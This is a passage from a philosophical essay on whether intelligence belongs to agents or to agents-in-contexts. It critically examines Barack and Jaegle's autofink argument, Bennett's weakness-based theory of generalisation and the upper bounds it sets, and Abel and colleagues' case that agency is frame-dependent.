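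Clark gave a similar answer. In a 2008 passage reproduced in Aizawa's post *Trust & Glue Versus Coupling "in the right way" 2* (2010), he wrote that what matters is the effect of a coupling, such as whether it makes information available for solving a problem. He and Robert Wilson later imagined a hippocampus inside a person's skull that exchanged nothing with the rest of the brain. They didn't think it would be part of the person's thinking, but they thought a hippocampus in a distant vat would be if it were connected well enough. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark attributed much of the dispute to "crossed wires", though he thought it concealed some real disagreements.

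The reply answers the charge of a fallacy, but Adams and Maher accept that it leaves the problem of what distinguishes the notebook from other things tightly coupled to a person. A bungee jumper and the cord, for example, are so tightly coupled that nobody can explain how one moves without mentioning the other, yet none of the jumper's thinking takes place in the cord.

Adams and Aizawa propose that thinking requires *non-derived content*, states that represent something without anyone having agreed that they should. The ink marks "53rd Street" refer to a street only by convention, while whatever represents the street in Inga's brain doesn't depend on such an agreement. They also argue that brains process information differently from any tool, and that human memory follows its own psychological laws, but they admit that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process cognitive. Adams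 and Maher agree that a mind needs non-derived content, but think that a system such as Otto and his notebook can have it if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what its symbols mean.

The parity principle gives fairly clear guidance about memory, because people know roughly what memory does. It gives much less guidance about intelligence, because McCarthy and his successors couldn't specify which computations count as intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* distinguishes *embedded* cognition, which depends deeply on its surroundings, from *extended* cognition, in which the surroundings are part of the thinking system. An internalist can therefore describe each example more modestly, accepting that the cognition is embedded but denying that it is extended.

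### Intelligence as a disposition

In *Extended Intelligence* (2022), the neuroscientist and philosopher David Barack and the DeepMind researcher Andrew Jaegle try to rule out the modest description for intelligence, and defend the bearer claim more directly than anyone before them. They hold that intelligence is a property of "agents-in-contexts", where the context can include the physical environment, other agents, language and technology. They present this as a claim about which things are intelligent, not about what the word means or how to test for intelligence.

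Their starting premise is that intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks successfully. A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as a glass's tendency to break when struck. Similarly, a student who is good at mathematics could solve problems they have never seen. The disposition comes in degrees, but there is a minimum. A rock can't play tennis at all, so it doesn't count as even a very bad tennis player.

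Barack and Jaegle reject the alternative that intelligence is a mechanism, because different mechanisms can be equally intelligent, as two people with rather different brains may be. McCarthy would have objected to their premise, because he counted only the computational part of an ability as intelligence, and a disposition to succeed includes more than that. Their argument therefore won't persuade anyone who agrees with him. Barack and Jaegle acknowledge that they assume the premise and offer only some initial reasons for it. The premise fits many tests of intelligence, as well as Legg and Hutter's measure, because all of these score performance.

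The other premise is that a disposition implies a true conditional sentence. For example, the fragility of a glass implies that it would break if someone struck it.

The philosopher C. B. Martin had described an awkward case for this premise. A wire would normally carry current when someone connects it to a charged battery, but a device attached to the wire makes it dead at the moment of connection. The wire seems disposed to conduct electricity, yet it would not conduct if someone connected it. Philosophers call such a device a *fink*.

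Barack and Jaegle reply that the conditional is about things as they actually are, and actual wires don't have such devices. Someone would have to change a wire or add something to it to make it fail in this way. They also weaken their premise, so that a disposition implies only that there is always some stimulus and some response for which the conditional is true, not that one particular stimulus produces the response in every possible world.

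### Things that block themselves

An *autofink* is a system that has a disposition but contains something that prevents the disposition from ever showing. Barack and Jaegle argue that autofinks cannot exist, because a system has a disposition only if it would respond when the stimulus occurs. If part of the system always blocks the response, the system doesn't have the disposition.

Not every philosopher would agree that autofinks are impossible. A pianist who can play a sonata but freezes in front of any audience seems to have an ability and a weakness that hides it, and both belong to the pianist. But if autofinks are impossible, Barack and Jaegle can use that to test whether someone has attributed a disposition to the right system. If a system would fail to respond even though nobody had added or changed anything, either it lacks the disposition or some other system has it.

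They demonstrate the test with a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket. When someone joins the three in the right way and screws in a bulb, the bulb lights. The three parts can form six smaller combinations:

- The battery can produce a current, but there is nothing to carry it to a bulb.
- The wire can carry a current, but it has no source.
- The socket can pass a current on to a bulb, but it doesn't receive one.
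- Each of the three pairs lacks whatever the remaining part would have supplied.

None of these combinations lights a bulb, so the disposition belongs to the battery, wire and socket together. Short-circuiting the system could still stop the bulb from lighting, but this would be an ordinary fink, because it changes the system.

Barack and Jaegle count the bulb as part of the stimulus rather than the system, which is odd because the system can't light anything without it. If the wire and socket also counted as part of the stimulus, the battery alone would pass the test, because it would light a bulb if someone connected it to one through them. Barack and Jaegle would answer that the battery is disposed only to produce current. This is a sensible way to describe batteries, but it doesn't come from the test. Someone must decide what belongs to the system and what belongs to the stimulus before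 applying the test, and the result depends on that decision.

### Otto, Notto and Wotto

Barack and Jaegle then apply the test to three people with Alzheimer's disease, in a variation on Clark and Chalmers's story in which Otto has no notebook.

- Otto sets out from his hotel in Manhattan for the Metropolitan Museum. He turns at random, and avoids the traffic and the East River. Because the streets form a grid, he gets there in the end.
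- Notto makes the same kind of journey with a notebook and gets there efficiently. If he lost the notebook, he would do no better than Otto.
- Wotto has lost his phone on a hike in the woods. Without streets to limit where he can go or cues that he is able to use, he wanders at random and can't find his way back to his car.

Barack and Jaegle set the standard for "navigating" so that Otto meets it and Wotto doesn't. Notto also meets it, so by this standard Otto and Notto are intelligent at navigation. Since all three have the same illness, Barack and Jaegle attribute the difference to the notebook and the street grid, and conclude that both are part of the system that navigates.

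A footnote adds that if Wotto didn't have his cognitive problems, he could learn to find his way by bent twigs or the angle of the sun. An internalist would give this case more prominence, because the woods stay the same while a change in the brain turns failure into success. The cases together support only the dependence claim, that results depend on both the person and the place.

The general argument has to do the rest. Its conclusion is that "every agent alone is an autofink", and Barack and Jaegle reach it in roughly these steps:

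1. Suppose that an agent, considered alone, has the disposition to perform some task.
2. Then there is a true conditional, which says that the agent would perform the task if it met a certain stimulus.
3. But agents generally can't perform tasks unless various parts of their context are present.
4. The agent alone would therefore fail, even though nobody had added anything to stop it, so it is its own fink.
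5. Nothing can be its own fink. The agent alone therefore doesn't have the disposition, and the agent-in-context does.

### A match needs oxygen

The same steps give the wrong result when applied to a match. Suppose a match is flammable. It won't light without oxygen, so the match alone would fail when someone struck it, even though nobody had added anything to stop it. The steps then imply that the match is its own fink, and that the match and the air together are flammable, rather than the match alone. But a match in an airless packet is still flammable in the ordinary sense, because it would light if someone took it out and struck it.

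The mistake is in the fourth step. The match's failure in an airless packet doesn't make it false that the match would light if someone struck it in air. That conditional is true of the match, and on Barack and Jaegle's account, a disposition requires only that some such conditional be true. The same holds for agents, and they say so when they first test Otto. They write that he isn't an autofink because he would navigate if someone placed him in Manhattan. Shortly afterwards, they write that Otto without Manhattan *is* an autofink. They first treat Manhattan as part of the stimulus and then as a missing part of the system, though nothing in the autofink test justifies the change.

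Another of their examples has a similar problem. A person may be disposed to stay awake after a cup of coffee but fall asleep anyway in air with too little oxygen. Barack and Jaegle treat the lack of oxygen as a fink, which means the person still has the disposition. But then the lack of streets in the woods could also be a fink, and Wotto could still have the disposition to navigate.

The philosopher David Lewis had proposed an account of dispositions that fits the match well. In Barack and Jaegle's version, a thing needs some property that lasts long enough for it to respond to the stimulus. They reject this account because they think describing the property in general terms would require mentioning the disposition again. But Lewis's own formula, which *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* gives in full, requires an *intrinsic* property,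 one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. The thing's intrinsic properties and the stimulus must together cause the response, but events outside the thing can also contribute. A match can therefore be flammable because of its chemistry, even though it also needs air to burn. By the same reasoning, an agent can have an ability that it can't use without help.

Whether all dispositions are intrinsic is an open question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A town may stop being vulnerable to attack when a neighbouring army builds a ring of forts around it, although nothing inside the town has changed. The vulnerability depended on the town's surroundings, but it belonged to the town, not to the town together with the empty fields around it. Intelligence might depend on an agent's surroundings in the same way. This seems to help Barack and Jaegle, but an extrinsic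 disposition can still belong to the agent alone.

An interactionist could object that the comparison with a match is unfair because agents have no standard surroundings. People call matches flammable because they take ordinary air for granted. Iron wire burns in pure oxygen, so the list of flammable things would change if the standard atmosphere did. But neither Manhattan nor the woods is the normal place to test a person's navigation. This is a good objection, but it supports the relativity claim. It shows that a statement about who is intelligent leaves out a condition, as a statement about what is flammable does, but not that the surroundings are part of what is intelligent.

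The interactionist could also argue that a notebook, unlike oxygen, guides Otto's choice of where to go. He turns left because he reads "left" in the notebook, whereas oxygen only keeps him alive. This argument is more promising, but it is Clark and Chalmers's argument about the notebook's role, and it doesn't depend on finks. It also works less well for the street grid, which limits where Otto can go but contains no record of the way to the museum.

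### Which conditions belong to the system

Barack and Jaegle anticipate the difficulty, which they call "profound", and illustrate it with a plant. The plant is disposed to produce oxygen and needs carbon dioxide to do so, but the carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant. Similarly, the notebook, the streets or society might only be conditions that an intelligent agent needs, rather than part of the thing that is intelligent.

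They call whatever makes a disposition possible its *grounds*. Internal grounds are part of the system that has the disposition, and external grounds are outside it. One can find the smallest system that performs the task by repeating the autofink test. But that system includes everything the task requires, even the carbon dioxide, so the test can't separate internal grounds from external ones.

They therefore add a *specificity condition*. For a given agent and type of task, a ground is internal only if it belongs to the smallest system that passes the test and isn't present across different types of task. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he also needs it to play tennis and solve equations, so it is external. The street grid helps him navigate but not solve equations, so it can be internal. One objection is that the condition would make Otto himself external, since he is present in all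 these tasks. Barack and Jaegle answer that the condition takes the agent for granted, because its purpose is to determine which parts of the context to add.

The condition gives the intended result for oxygen but strange results elsewhere. Clark and Chalmers's Otto uses his notebook for almost everything, so the notebook is present across many types of task and would count as external. If he used it only for addresses, it could be internal. Making the notebook useful for more types of task would therefore weaken the case for counting it as part of what is intelligent. Language would also count as external for this reason, although Barack and Jaegle name it as part of an agent's context. A tennis ball, however, is necessary for tennis and not for equations, so it would be part of the system that is intelligent at tennis.

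The condition also gives the wrong answer when adapted to the match. Oxygen is necessary for a match to burn but not for it to float or snap in two, so a similar rule for matches would make oxygen part of what is flammable. Barack and Jaegle state their condition only for agents and tasks. But people disagree about the right answer in those cases, so if the condition applies only there, it is hard to tell whether it is correct.

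They don't claim that their two conditions together are necessary or sufficient for identifying the intelligent system, though they think the conditions cover a range of central cases such as Otto's. They also allow that the system's boundary may be vague, which is reasonable, since a heart has vague edges too. A more serious problem is that they offer no condition they consider sufficient. Without one, the argument establishes that agents need contexts but leaves open whether any part of a context belongs to the intelligent system.

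The size of the disagreement also depends on what Barack and Jaegle mean by an agent. They minimally define it as a policy together with the apparatus that carries it out, which is close to an optimising kernel. Otto's legs may then be part of his context. Someone who thinks of the agent as a whole living person can agree that a policy cannot navigate without a body, and still hold that the intelligence belongs to the person. Barack and Jaegle add that they would be happy for someone to say that agents *are* agents-in-contexts. That is roughly what Clark and Chalmers said about Otto, and much of the dispute would then be about where to draw the agent's boundary.

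### The toolmaker and the button pusher

Barack and Jaegle conclude from their thesis that intelligence is *context-bound*, because nothing is intelligent apart from a context; *task-particular*, because a system is intelligent only with respect to some set of tasks; and *incommensurable*, because no single scale can rank all agents.

To illustrate the first conclusion, they imagine two toolmakers. Fred lives in the Mousterian period of the Old Stone Age. After a long apprenticeship and years of experiments, he makes the sharpest and most reliable hand axes available. George lives in the year 3000, in an automated city in the clouds, where robots look after him and language models answer his questions. His job is to press a few buttons to make machines produce tool parts at great speed.

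Fred seems more intelligent than George, but George's tools are far better and he makes many more of them. George would also do better on a modern aptitude test, which he half-heartedly prepared for at school, but he would do badly on a test of the skills Fred needs to survive.

One could try to remove the effect of surroundings by raising both Fred and George from infancy in George's world. Many people would expect Fred to end up running the company. Barack and Jaegle object that Fred succeeded partly because his traits suited his own time. His family had access to apprenticeships, he could submit to a master for years, and his hands were unusually precise. In George's world, Fred's tolerance of failure might still help him, but his obedience might hold him back.

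This is a good reason not to assume that Fred would win, but it doesn't make the experiment meaningless. If researchers could raise many children like Fred and many like George in the same city, they could compare how the two groups turned out. The result might differ in another city, as the relativity claim implies.

The factory is a better example for the internalist. Barack and Jaegle mention that it keeps producing parts, though less efficiently, when George isn't paying attention. Most of its output therefore provides no evidence about George. Fred's axes, by contrast, don't get made without him. If intelligence belongs to the agent-in-context, George-in-his-factory counts as highly intelligent at toolmaking even though George contributes very little, and most people would want to know what George contributes.

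They support the second conclusion by arguing that changing the context can change the task. A mathematics exam with a calculator requires a student to enter digits correctly, while the same exam without one requires mental arithmetic or work on paper. They also note that nobody has a good way to count tasks. Two theorists may describe the same task differently, and one formal description may fit several tasks. This is a problem for anyone who defines general intelligence by the number of tasks a system can perform, including Shah, who measured an object's generality this way.

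Barack and Jaegle apply the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence. They write that it is impossible in the strict sense, because no system performs well regardless of its context. They consider the objection that someone might build a machine that did better than the smartest person at every task people now do. They answer that the technology behind such a machine would change the human context too, so the right comparison would be with people who could use the machine.

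That comparison is legitimate, but it can't be the only one. If people always get credit for what a machine in their surroundings does, no machine could ever outperform them, however little they contributed. One can also compare the machine with people who have every modern tool except that machine. Elsewhere in the paper, Barack and Jaegle put the point more moderately, saying that truly general intelligence is incoherent unless "general" is qualified. The Google DeepMind definition of superintelligence that refers to teams of experts with 2010 technology includes such a qualification.

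### Otto in the morning and Otto in the evening

If any change of context produced a new system, Otto with his notebook would be one system in the morning and a different one in the evening. No test result would apply to a second occasion, and the word "intelligent" would be useless.

Barack and Jaegle answer with an analogy to fitting a line, $y=mx+b$. The slope $m$ and the intercept $b$ are *parameters*, and changing either of them gives a different line. $x$ and $y$ are *variables*, which change along a single line. Similarly, some changes in an agent's circumstances produce a new agent-in-context and others don't. For example, the notebook might be a parameter and the time of day a variable.

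This answers the charge that their view *makes* intelligence maximally specific. But they decline to say which properties are parameters, and they accept that their view is consistent with all of them being parameters, in which case no two contexts would be the same. Their view therefore allows that result without requiring it. Someone has to decide which changes matter, just as someone has to choose a reference machine for Legg and Hutter's measure. For an internalist, by contrast, Otto remains the same agent from morning to evening as long as he hasn't changed much.

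Barack and Jaegle face a related objection when they discuss agents that move. Suppose an agent performs many tasks in context X and almost none in context Y. We have to describe this as one agent doing well in X and badly in Y, which makes it sound as if intelligence belongs to the agent after all. Barack and Jaegle reply that "A is intelligent" is short for "A-in-X is intelligent". That may be right, but one could also say that "the match is flammable" is short for "the match is flammable in air". An internalist can go further and draw up a profile of how well the agent would do in X, Y and any other context of interest. Each entry mentions a context, but the whole profile belongs to the agent and stays with it when it moves.

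### Whether agents can be compared

The third conclusion, incommensurability, would matter most to anyone who tests people or machines. In Barack and Jaegle's example, agent A scores 1 on test I and 0 on test II, while agent B scores 0.5 on both. Someone who counts the tests equally has to call the agents equally intelligent, although A is brilliant at one test and B is mediocre at both. Barack and Jaegle also cite Crosby and Shevlin's contrast between a "Fragile Genius", who is excellent under a few conditions, and a "Resilient Expert", who does fairly well under many.

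Adding an invented agent C makes it clearer how much of this is a problem:

| | Test I | Test II | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

C does better than B on both tests, so C ranks higher whatever the weights. The order of A and C depends on the weights, as it did in the two mazes, and A ranks higher only if test I has more than 6/7 of the weight. So only some pairs of agents have a definite order over these tests. This is weaker than incommensurability, which would leave no pair in a definite order.

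Barack and Jaegle accept much of this. They write that incommensurability doesn't arise when researchers run several agents on the same set of tasks in a fixed context. In their view, such a comparison measures how well agents do at the single task of scoring highly on those tests, so anyone who wants to predict how the agents will do among people should make the tests as much like human tasks and surroundings as possible.

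They even allow comparisons between different contexts. They say that Otto with a notebook is more intelligent than Otto without one, because he reaches his goal more often. On their view these are two different agents-in-contexts, so a shared measure of navigation is enough to compare them. Incommensurability then means only that no single ranking covers all agents, contexts and tasks until someone chooses how to combine the results. This is the relativity claim, which doesn't require the bearer claim. Leike and Hutter reached a similar conclusion about universal intelligence while assigning every score to a policy.

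Barack and Jaegle end by advising readers to expect less from intelligence tests and to improve the contexts of AI systems as well as their algorithms and hardware. An internalist could follow this advice too. If a developer gives a model better tools and it completes more tasks, that is good evidence that the model's surroundings matter, whether or not the tools are part of what is intelligent.

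## Software, hardware and frames of reference, 2023 to 2025

Barack and Jaegle defined an agent, at a minimum, as a policy together with the apparatus that carries it out. In AI the policy is usually a program and the apparatus a computer, and researchers often discuss the program as if the computer made no difference. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, argues that claims about how intelligent a program is by itself are subjective, because what a program does depends on whatever interprets it. Bennett offers an alternative theory that is meant to give objective limits on intelligence.

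### Three nested functions

Let $f_1$ be software, $f_2$ the interpreter that runs it, and $f_3$ the reality in which someone wants a result. The result is then $f_3(f_2(f_1))$. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) takes $f_2$ to be the hardware, which turns a program into behaviour, and $f_3$ to be the environment, which turns that behaviour into a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. The people who built the system belong to $f_3$ because they decide whether it has done what they wanted.

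Suppose a program controls a robot that succeeds if it faces a lamp. The program sends the signal 1 and stops. In one robot, this signal starts a left turn. In another, someone has crossed the wires, so it starts a right turn.

| | Lamp on the left | Lamp on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal wiring | 1 | 0 |
| Crossed wiring | 0 | 1 |

The program is the same in all four cases, and nobody can tell whether it succeeds unless they know the wiring and the position of the lamp.

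One can still compare programs. A program that turns the robot, checks whether the lamp has moved closer to the centre of the robot's view, and turns the robot the other way if it hasn't would succeed in all four cases. An internalist would call it the more intelligent of the two programs, although neither does anything without a robot. But an interpreter that garbled the better program and ran the worse one properly would reverse the order, so the comparison assumes some range of interpreters, which is the relativity claim applied to interpreters instead of mazes.

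Bennett's main evidence is Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI's optimality depends on the choice of reference machine. This fits the analogy badly. The reference machine isn't a computer that stands between AIXI and the world. It fixes how much weight AIXI gives to each hypothesis, so it is part of how the agent reasons, and a programmer who moved an approximation of AIXI to another make of laptop would move those weights along with it. The theorems therefore show that a program's built-in assumptions matter, which isn't the same as showing that its hardware matters. (Bennett admits to "significant abuse of notation" in applying the three functions to AIXI.)

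The term *computational dualism* alludes to René Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances connected by the pineal gland in the brain. Bennett argues that AI researchers have kept this view but replaced the gland with a Turing machine. Software, Bennett says, is only the configuration of some hardware.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had taken nearly the opposite position. In the notes that begin with *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, Sutton (2001) called the mind "computational, not material" and the hardware often unimportant. He considered information a way of describing physical events, not a ghostly substance, and thought this description was sometimes more revealing than the events' physical properties. Two makes of computer that run the same chess program will choose the same moves if they have enough time and memory, which is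 a good reason to discuss the program alone. The argument is weaker for robots because their motors and sensors differ.

### The mind as part of the environment

Bennett calls his alternative *pancomputational enactivism*. Enactivism holds that mind, body and environment are inseparable and that thinking happens through what an organism does. Pancomputationalism holds that everything is a computational system. Bennett reorders the functions as $f_2(f_3(f_1))$, where the laws of nature are the interpreter, the environment is what they run, and the mind is something inside the environment. He sees little point in distinguishing the agent from everything else.

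The formal version starts from very little. The example below uses a room that Ann and Bob may enter.

- A *state* is one way the environment can be. Here there are four: both are in (1), only Ann is in (2), only Bob is in (3), and the room is empty (4).
- A *declarative program* is anything that is true or false of a state, and Bennett identifies it with the set of states where it is true. "Ann is in" is $a=\{1,2\}$, "Bob is in" is $b=\{1,3\}$, and "someone is in" is $c=\{1,2,3\}$.
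- A *vocabulary* is the set of programs available to a particular body or computer, here $a$, $b$ and $c$. Bennett calls the resulting window on the world an *abstraction layer*.
- A *statement* is a set of programs from the vocabulary that can all be true at once. All eight possible sets qualify here, including the empty one, because $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all true in state 1.
- The *extension* of a statement consists of every statement that contains it, including the statement itself. These are its *completions*, since they add detail to it.
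- A *task* is a set of inputs, together with those of their completions that count as correct outputs.
- A *correct policy* is a statement that, among the completions of the inputs, allows all the correct outputs and no others. A "policy" in this sense is a constraint and not a rule for choosing the next action.
- The *weakness* of a policy is the number of statements in its extension.

Let the only input be $\{c\}$, "someone is in". Its completions are $\{c\}$, $\{a,c\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{a,b,c\}$. Let the correct outputs be the two that mention Ann, $\{a,c\}$ and $\{a,b,c\}$. Then each of the eight statements either is or isn't a correct policy:

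| Policy | Outputs it allows | Correct? | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{\}$ | All four | No | 8 |
| $\{a\}$ | $\{a,c\}$, $\{a,b,c\}$ | Yes | 4 |
| $\{b\}$ | $\{b,c\}$, $\{a,b,c\}$ | No | 4 |
| $\{c\}$ | All four | No | 4 |
| $\{a,b\}$ | $\{a,b,c\}$ | No | 2 |
| $\{a,c\}$ | $\{a,c\}$, $\{a,b,c\}$ | Yes | 2 |
| $\{b,c\}$ | $\{b,c\}$, $\{a,b,c\}$ | No | 2 |
| $\{a,b,c\}$ | $\{a,b,c\}$ | No | 1 |

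Two policies are correct, and a learner who prefers weakness picks $\{a\}$. Bennett states the principle as "explanations should be no more specific than necessary", and intends it to replace the preference for simplicity that AIXI relies on. In this example, a learner who prefers simplicity would also pick $\{a\}$, since it is the shorter policy.

### Why weakness should help

A learner sees a few examples, which make up a small task, and needs a policy that will also be correct for the larger task they came from. Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, gives a formula for the probability that a policy $\pi$ which is correct for the small task will also be correct for the larger one:

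$$p=\frac{2^{n(\pi)}}{2^{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of statements that are not completions of the known inputs, and $n(\pi)$ is how many of those $\pi$ allows. In the example there are four such statements: $\{\}$, $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$ and $\{a,b\}$. The policy $\{a\}$ allows two of them, so its probability is $4/16$. The policy $\{a,c\}$ allows none, so its probability is $1/16$, a quarter of that of the weaker policy $\{a\}$.

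The formula's assumption that all tasks are equally likely is suspect, because equal weights made all search algorithms tie in the no-free-lunch theorem. Bennett still finds a best policy under this assumption by counting a larger task as a success whenever the policy allows all of its correct outputs. But a correct policy must also forbid the incorrect ones. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024), which uses the same formalism, says that the outputs a correct policy allows must "match exactly" those of the task.

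If a policy must match the correct outputs exactly and every task is equally likely, weakness gives no advantage. Suppose that the larger task adds the input $\{b\}$, "Bob is in", which brings in two new outputs, $\{b\}$ and $\{a,b\}$. If the earlier verdicts stand, there are four possibilities, because each new output can be correct or incorrect. The policy $\{a\}$ allows $\{a,b\}$ and forbids $\{b\}$, so it is correct in one case out of four. The policy $\{a,c\}$ forbids both, so it is also correct in one. The same holds for any other set of new inputs, because each policy fits exactly one way of marking the outputs right or wrong.

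Requiring only that a policy allow the correct outputs would fix the formula, but then the empty policy, which allows everything, would generalise to every task. A more promising fix is to assume that every input has at least one correct output. A very specific policy may allow no output for an unfamiliar input, and under this assumption it would then be certain to fail. The assumption is sensible for the tasks people care about, but it concerns which tasks occur, and Bennett chose equal weights to avoid any assumption of that kind, on the ground that the environment is impartial between goals.

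### Sums with missing bits

Bennett also tested weakness on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the answer, so that $2+3=5$ could be written 10110101. The 16 possible inputs gave 16 correct strings. The program deleted the same bit from every string, and the task was to restore it. The program used some of the correct strings as examples to find two policies, the weakest correct one and the shortest. It counted a policy as having generalised only if it reproduced all 16 strings and no others. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

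| Examples seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest policies generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest. Bennett's later papers call this a "110–500% improvement", but those figures are percentages *of* the shortest policies' rate, so the improvement was 10% to 400%. The fivefold difference is 5% against 1%, and the 1.1-fold difference is 11% against 10%, which is well within the margin of error. The results with 14 examples are much more convincing.

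This is decent evidence that weakness is a good rule of thumb for such problems. It isn't evidence for the theorem, since addition is nothing like a task drawn at random from all possible tasks. It also doesn't test Kolmogorov complexity, the kind of simplicity that AIXI uses, because "shortest" here means the policy with the fewest programs from the vocabulary.

Bennett's doubt that simplicity fully explains generalisation is better supported. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), which surveys explanations of why neural networks generalise, finds that nobody has proved a link between the simplicity of an individual model and its success on new data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks on which neural networks' usual bias towards simple functions is not the best one, and improves results by fitting part of the network's design to the dataset. That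 finding counts against the view that any one bias, including a bias towards weakness, is best for every task.

### Choosing the words

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) calls dependence on a particular programming language the main limitation of the theory of induction behind AIXI. Bennett claims that weakness avoids the problem because it is a property of *function* (what a policy does) rather than *form* (how someone writes it down).

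The room with Ann and Bob casts doubt on this. "Ann is in" and "Ann is in and someone is in" are true in the same states, but one has a weakness of 4 and the other a weakness of 2. The measure depends on wording because it counts statements rather than states.

Weakness also depends on which other programs are in the vocabulary. "Ann is in" and "Bob is in" both have a weakness of 4. Adding a program for "Ann is alone", $\{2\}$, which is compatible with Ann's being in but not with Bob's, raises the weakness of "Ann is in" to 6 and leaves "Bob is in" at 4. Adding "Bob is alone", $\{3\}$, instead raises "Bob is in" to 6 and leaves "Ann is in" at 4. By Bennett's formula, the statement with the greater weakness is more likely to hold in a random task, so one extra program determines which statement generalises better, though nothing about the room has changed. Hibbard's rigged reference machines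 had much the same effect on universal intelligence.

*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) considers what would happen without an abstraction layer, when the vocabulary contains every possible program. Any statement could then be reduced to a single program that is true in the same states. All policies could be equally short, so their length would not indicate how well they generalise. This is right, but the proof also assumes that the single program has the same extension as the longer statement. By the paper's own definition, each statement belongs to its own extension, and two different statements never have the same one.

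The paper offers an explanation of why simple models do well in practice. Real vocabularies are finite, and processes with goals shape them. Engineers design programming languages so that useful things are easy to express, and natural selection may shape animals' bodies in a similar way. If short expressions tend to stand for widely useful constraints, simplicity and success will go together without one causing the other. Bennett argues for this only briefly, but it should appeal to interactionists, because it implies that where a learner's vocabulary works well depends on the surroundings that formed it.

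Bennett says that weakness is the best guide "in the context of a fixed abstraction layer". Similarly, AIXI is the best agent in the context of a fixed reference machine. If depending on a fixed context makes the claim about AIXI subjective, the claim about weakness is subjective too. If Bennett's claim is objective because it states that condition, Legg and Hutter could have made theirs objective in the same way.

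By 2025 Bennett had defined agent A as more adaptable than agent B if A completes every task that B completes and some others. This relation, called dominance, doesn't require weighting the tasks. It is objective once the list of tasks is settled, but it leaves many pairs of agents unranked.

### An upper bound and what follows from it

To find the limits of intelligence, Bennett lets the vocabulary vary as well as the policy. The *utility* of intelligence for a task is

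$$\epsilon=\max_{\pi}\big(|E_\pi|-|O|\big)$$

where $|E_\pi|$ is the weakness of a correct policy and $|O|$ is the number of correct outputs. In the example it is $4-2=2$. The upper bound on intelligent behaviour for a given task is the vocabulary with the greatest utility, combined with the weakest correct policy in that vocabulary. What reaches the bound is therefore a policy together with a body. This supports counting the body as part of what is intelligent, but not the rest of the surroundings, which enter mainly through the task.

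Utility is an imperfect guide to good vocabularies. Adding a program that is true in all four states, such as "the room exists", adds no information about who is in, but it doubles the number of statements and raises utility from 2 to 4. Bennett concedes that, beyond some point, utility can grow without the policies improving.

Utility is greatest when the vocabulary contains every program. Four states allow 16 programs and 942 statements. A world with 300 states would allow about $10^{90}$ programs, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Bennett calls the bound unattainable because physical systems have finite vocabularies and large vocabularies make learning intractable. He concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited, than has been theorised".

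"More limited" is true compared with AIXI. But it was already well known that no computer can run AIXI, and arguments about dangerous AI don't depend on it. Yudkowsky's, for example, depends only on machines being much more capable than people. An unattainable bound doesn't rule out such machines unless someone shows that it is close to human ability, and Bennett doesn't estimate where it lies.

The bound also concerns only how efficiently a system learns from examples and, as with Chollet's measure, a system that learns inefficiently could still be very capable. The three functions are, if anything, a reason to worry, because if behaviour depends on $f_2$ and $f_3$ as well as on the program, a program that behaved well on one machine, in one setting, might not do so in another. The safety claim therefore needs a separate argument.

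### Four properties of an agent

Bennett wanted to remove the dependence on an interpreter. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) accept a similar dependence and generalise it in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that measuring a system's *agency*, its capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, requires first adopting a *reference frame*, a set of prior commitments about what to count.

They divide agency into four properties, largely following the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his co-workers. They use a thermostat as their running example.

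*Individuality* means that a boundary separates the system from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, where the stick can count as part of the person or not, depending on the activity. Similarly, in a program that learns with a neural network, the agent could be the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. The best policy can depend on where the boundary is drawn.

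A system must also be the *source of its own actions*. A bird that flaps its wings seems to qualify, while a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. Causal models can make the idea precise, but the answer then depends on which variables the modeller includes. In a model with only a thermostat, a heater and a room, the thermostat starts the heating. If the model also includes the owner who set the dial, the owner may look like the source instead.

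*Normativity* means having goals, but every system seems to have some. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could be trying to convince everyone that it is a rock. The same problem arises formally when researchers infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. If every outcome earns a reward of zero, every action is optimal, so the zero reward fits whatever the agent does. To exclude such answers, researchers have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

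The remaining property is *adaptivity*, which means that what a system takes in affects what it does. A rule that turns a heater on below 20° and off above it seems adaptive, because its output changes with the temperature. But the rule never changes, and the same temperature always produces the same output, so by another standard it is fixed.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency, which requires all four properties, also depends on the frame. Their examples establish that each judgement needs a prior choice, but not that the choice is always "arbitrary", as the paper calls it. Two plausible frames may give different answers about a thermostat but the same answer about a bird. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is purely philosophical, with no formal definition of a frame and no proof, and that it is unclear which principles for selecting frames are defensible. They also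 leave open how agency relates to intelligence.

### Goals and observers

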